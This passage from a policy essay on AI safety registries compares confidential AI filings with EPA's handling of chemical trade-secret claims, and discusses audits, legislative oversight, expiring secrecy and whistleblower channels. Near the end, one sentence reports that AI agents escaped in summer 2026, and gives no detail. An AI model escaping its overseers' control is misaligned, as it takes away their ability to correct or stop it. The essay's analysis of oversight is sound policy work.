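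EPA has struggled to keep up with the reviews. Of 25,027 cases, it had made a final decision in 10,693 and closed another 6,814 without one, leaving 7,520 unresolved. (EPA lists 17,364 as still under review, which doesn't match its other figures.) The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA Lacks Complete Guidance for the New Chemicals Program* (2023) concluded that the division reviewing new chemicals could not be sure the process worked as intended. The inspector general later found that staffing had not kept up with the work the reform created, according to the National Law Review.

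Delays in reviewing a filing matter more when only officials can read it. Companies must tell EPA if they learn that a chemical may pose a substantial risk. EPA automatically puts the non-confidential notices online, where any scientist can read them, but only officials can read the confidential versions. In October 2025, EPA announced that it was dealing with a backlog of more than 3,000 risk notices that staff still had to review and send to the right offices.

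Under TSCA, companies also generally can't claim confidentiality for health and safety information. EDF complains that EPA has still let some companies hide the name of the chemical in a risk notice, which makes the notice much less useful. An AI law could similarly say that the conclusion of a safety test is never a trade secret. Officials could still withhold a conclusion that would help someone misuse the model, but not merely because publishing it would hurt sales.

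The definition of safety information would then matter. EDF challenged EPA's definition of a health and safety study as too narrow, but the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld it. In the same case, chemical manufacturers objected that a company further down the supply chain might report a chemical without knowing its exact identity, and so be unable to claim secrecy for it. The court agreed. An AI registry should likewise ensure that a cloud provider or outside tester can't forfeit a developer's secret by filling in a form carelessly.

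An AI registry would have far fewer secrecy claims to review than EPA does. If fifteen developers each claimed secrecy for ten items a year, officials would have 150 claims to judge, or about three a week. They could review every claim instead of a sample.

### Ways to check secret filings

Some checks can expose a poor filing or a negligent office without putting the filing itself online.

| Check | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
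|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor with full access | Test results that contradict a filing | Dangers that nobody asked the auditor to look for |
| Legislative committee | An office that lacks staff or ignores filings | Technical mistakes in a filing |
| Aggregate report | Backlogs and changes from year to year | What a particular developer did wrong |
| Time limit on secrecy | Old mistakes and claims that no longer make sense | Anything urgent |
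| Whistleblower channel | Deliberate omissions and problems nobody wrote down | Problems that employees haven't noticed or are afraid to report |

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. Auditors need full access, because someone who sees only the filing can check little more than whether it is consistent. Suppose Alder Labs reports that Kestrel 2 scored 41 per cent in biology. An auditor who can read the company's test logs might find that the filing left out a second run, which scored 66 per cent. But if Alder Labs never tested whether the model could help with chemical weapons, the logs would contain no result, and the auditor could report the gap only if the audit covered the choice of tests.

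By 2028, developers will have been filing in other states for several years. The first auditors should examine some of those earlier filings too. Otherwise, a company could improve its records just before the audit and never have to explain the old ones.

California's AB 1405 provides for a state register of AI auditors. This would help officials identify auditors, but a registered auditor can still do poor work. The register would be more useful if each entry listed the developers the auditor had worked for and any complaints upheld by officials. Readers could then see if a firm earned most of its money from one developer, which might make it reluctant to criticise that developer.

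An auditor hired to examine a developer also won't usually notice that the regulator has ignored the developer's filings. Much of what the public knows about how EPA handles companies' secrecy claims comes from GAO and EPA's own inspector general, who could investigate the agency without publishing the companies' secrets. The law creating a registry should give a similar watchdog the right to open any file, including restricted ones, under the same storage rules as the registry's staff.

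Legislators can ask whether the office is doing its job, even if they can't judge a biology transcript. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires DIGIT's annual report to go to the leaders of both parties in each chamber, and to the senior member of each party on two technology committees. Including both parties is sensible because the governor's opponents have more reason to ask awkward questions. But the report must leave out trade secrets and anything that would compromise security, so a committee that relied on it would never see what DIGIT had overlooked. A few members and a technical adviser would learn much more by reading a sample of the filings in a closed meeting.

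Legislative oversight is especially important in New York because the Act gives private citizens no right to sue. If the attorney general decides not to act on a false filing, nobody else can use the Act to take the developer to court.

An outsider can use EPA's aggregate statistics to calculate how often claims fail, estimate the backlog and notice that one of the totals is wrong, without learning any company's secrets. Statistics about the regulator's work are also much easier to anonymize than incident reports. If DIGIT announced that it had asked follow-up questions about six summaries, readers would learn about its work but couldn't identify the companies.

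### When secrets should expire

The first ten-year confidentiality claims under TSCA began to expire in June 2026. A company must request an extension at least 30 days before its claim expires, according to EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026). EPA must review every request and aims to decide within 30 days. If EPA's notice or review is late, it withholds the information until that step is complete. If the company doesn't request an extension, the claim expires and EPA may publish the information without further warning (EPA, 2026).

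Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* reports that EPA expects this process to affect several thousand submissions through the end of 2027, so it is too early to say how much will become public. Industry representatives told GAO in 2005 that renewing confidentiality claims wouldn't be disruptive if companies had to do it only after a considerable time, such as five years or more. They accepted that some information stops being a trade secret.

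Ten years would be too long to keep most AI filings secret. A competitor might care a great deal about Kestrel 2's exact training compute in 2027, but would have little use for it by 2037. Two or three years would be more reasonable for compute figures and ordinary test scores, with an extension if the developer could show that it still used the same methods.

If a developer doesn't respond, the registry should release its old trade secrets but keep hazardous information, such as dangerous transcripts, restricted until an official has reviewed it. A bankrupt developer won't ask for an extension, but its transcripts could still help someone make a pathogen.

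A time limit on secrecy can't help anyone respond to a current danger. It may still make people more careful, because an official who approves a poor filing in 2027 knows that the public could read it in 2030.

### Employees who know what a filing leaves out

An auditor who looks only at a company's records could miss an alarming test that the company ran and decided not to write up, but an employee may know about it. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a danger, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. New York's Act has no whistleblower section, though other state laws may protect an employee. She could report an incident to DIGIT, but the office wouldn't have to review her report.

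Whistleblower channels work best when employees know what the company has told the government. A safety researcher who has never seen the quarterly summary can't tell that it omits her results. Before filing the summary, developers could let the staff who ran the tests read the relevant part, which would take little time and might also catch honest mistakes.

The registry's staff also need protection when they report problems. Suppose an official at DIGIT finds forty unread summaries in a folder, and her manager tells her to forget about them. A law that punishes every disclosure might stop her from telling anyone. The law should let her report the problem to an inspector general or an authorised legislator, who could then check the folder without making its contents public.

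### California's first year

Under SB 53, a large developer that followed the usual three-month schedule would have sent California three or four summaries of the risks from its internal models by the end of 2026. Nothing public seems to show whether those filings have led to anything, such as an investigation, a penalty or a change in how a company uses a model. The public learned from the companies involved about the AI agents that escaped in summer 2026.

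This silence could mean that the summaries contained nothing alarming, that officials raised problems privately and persuaded companies to fix them, or that hardly anyone read them. California's first annual report is due from January 2027, but the law requires it to cover safety incidents, so it may not mention the summaries.

The Office of Emergency Services could remove much of the doubt by publishing how many summaries it received, how many a specialist read, how often it asked for more information, and how often a developer changed something as a result.
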